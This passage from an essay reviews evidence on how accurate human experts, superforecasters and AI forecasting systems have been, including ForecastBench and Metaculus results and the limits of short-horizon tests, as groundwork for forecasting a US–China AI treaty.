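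Experts forecasting within their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst of the tournament's groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This mildly supports taking a superforecaster's treaty forecast as seriously as a diplomat's, at least over two or three years.

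Individual participants still failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute partly attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A treaty question has the same structure. If the chance of agreement in a given year is 5%, a rule that always says 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.0500, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster has 0.0475. But in each year without an agreement, the rule scores 0 and the forecaster 0.0025, so the rule loses ground only in the year of an agreement, which is the event people care about. The log score would penalize that miss far more heavily, but also only in that year.

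The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, which is a reason to prefer even a small crowd's ladder to one person's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend.

The participants underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems actually achieved on four benchmarks, and experts assigned 24.6%. For gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both errors matter for forecasting an agreement, because fast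 AI progress can alarm governments, but slow institutions still have to act. If forecasters keep making both errors, they will expect governments to become alarmed later than they do and underestimate how long a treaty takes after that.

Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on risks by 2100. An excellent record on questions about 2024 is therefore little extra reason to trust someone's forecasts for the end of the century. A forecast for 2035 falls between those dates, in a range the tournament hasn't yet tested.

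### How accurate AI forecasters have been

In 2026 AI systems caught up with skilled people on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. One from Cassi AI ranked above that median on questions from prediction platforms. On 5 September an AI system won Metaculus' seasonal tournament for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The winning system's developer had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

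*AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly comparisons between professional forecasters and bots, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The professionals led in all four, though one of the gaps was not statistically significant. The last gap was the widest.

A statistically indistinguishable result doesn't establish that the AI systems and superforecasters are equally accurate. For Cassi AI the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large would appear 41% of the time if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a race against people who left the track two years ago. Good Judgment sells human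 forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself says the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

A more important objection for treaty questions is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on its platform questions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 entrants had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. So a good score on those questions may mainly reflect skill at relying on the market price at the right times. That skill helps little on the Manifold question about a shared safety test, which had no traders.

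de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, is more impressed. He is a skilled forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, and a year earlier he had thought that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks they are close, though he compares the tournaments to exhibition matches. He sees their main advantage in research, since a system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. An agent that followed every Chinese ministry statement on AI would plainly be useful here.

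But the evidence covers short periods. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions are skewed towards the shortest horizons, and the Metaculus tournament lasts about four months. The automated 7% forecast for a shared US–China test had a 632-day horizon.

Astral Codex Ten, reporting conversations with people at the institute, lists several abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. This makes any AI answer to "How likely is a treaty if there is a major accident?" less reliable. Causal questions, such as whether an accident would *bring about* a treaty, are harder still. The institute is studying them with Freeciv,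 a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

AI systems, like people, have also tended to underestimate AI progress. One possible reason is that both start from historical rates, which work well in most fields. Another is that progress in different areas of AI is so closely linked that several years of wrong forecasts amount to one large error. Telling a system to assume rapid progress doesn't seem to help. The institute's experts said that it then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out the consequences. A treaty forecast that assumes powerful AI by 2030 has to account for those consequences, including how frightened the two governments would be.

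There is hardly any record of how well forecasts over many years have done. Astral Codex Ten cites only one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, which tested human forecasters. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030, when the institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over five to eight.
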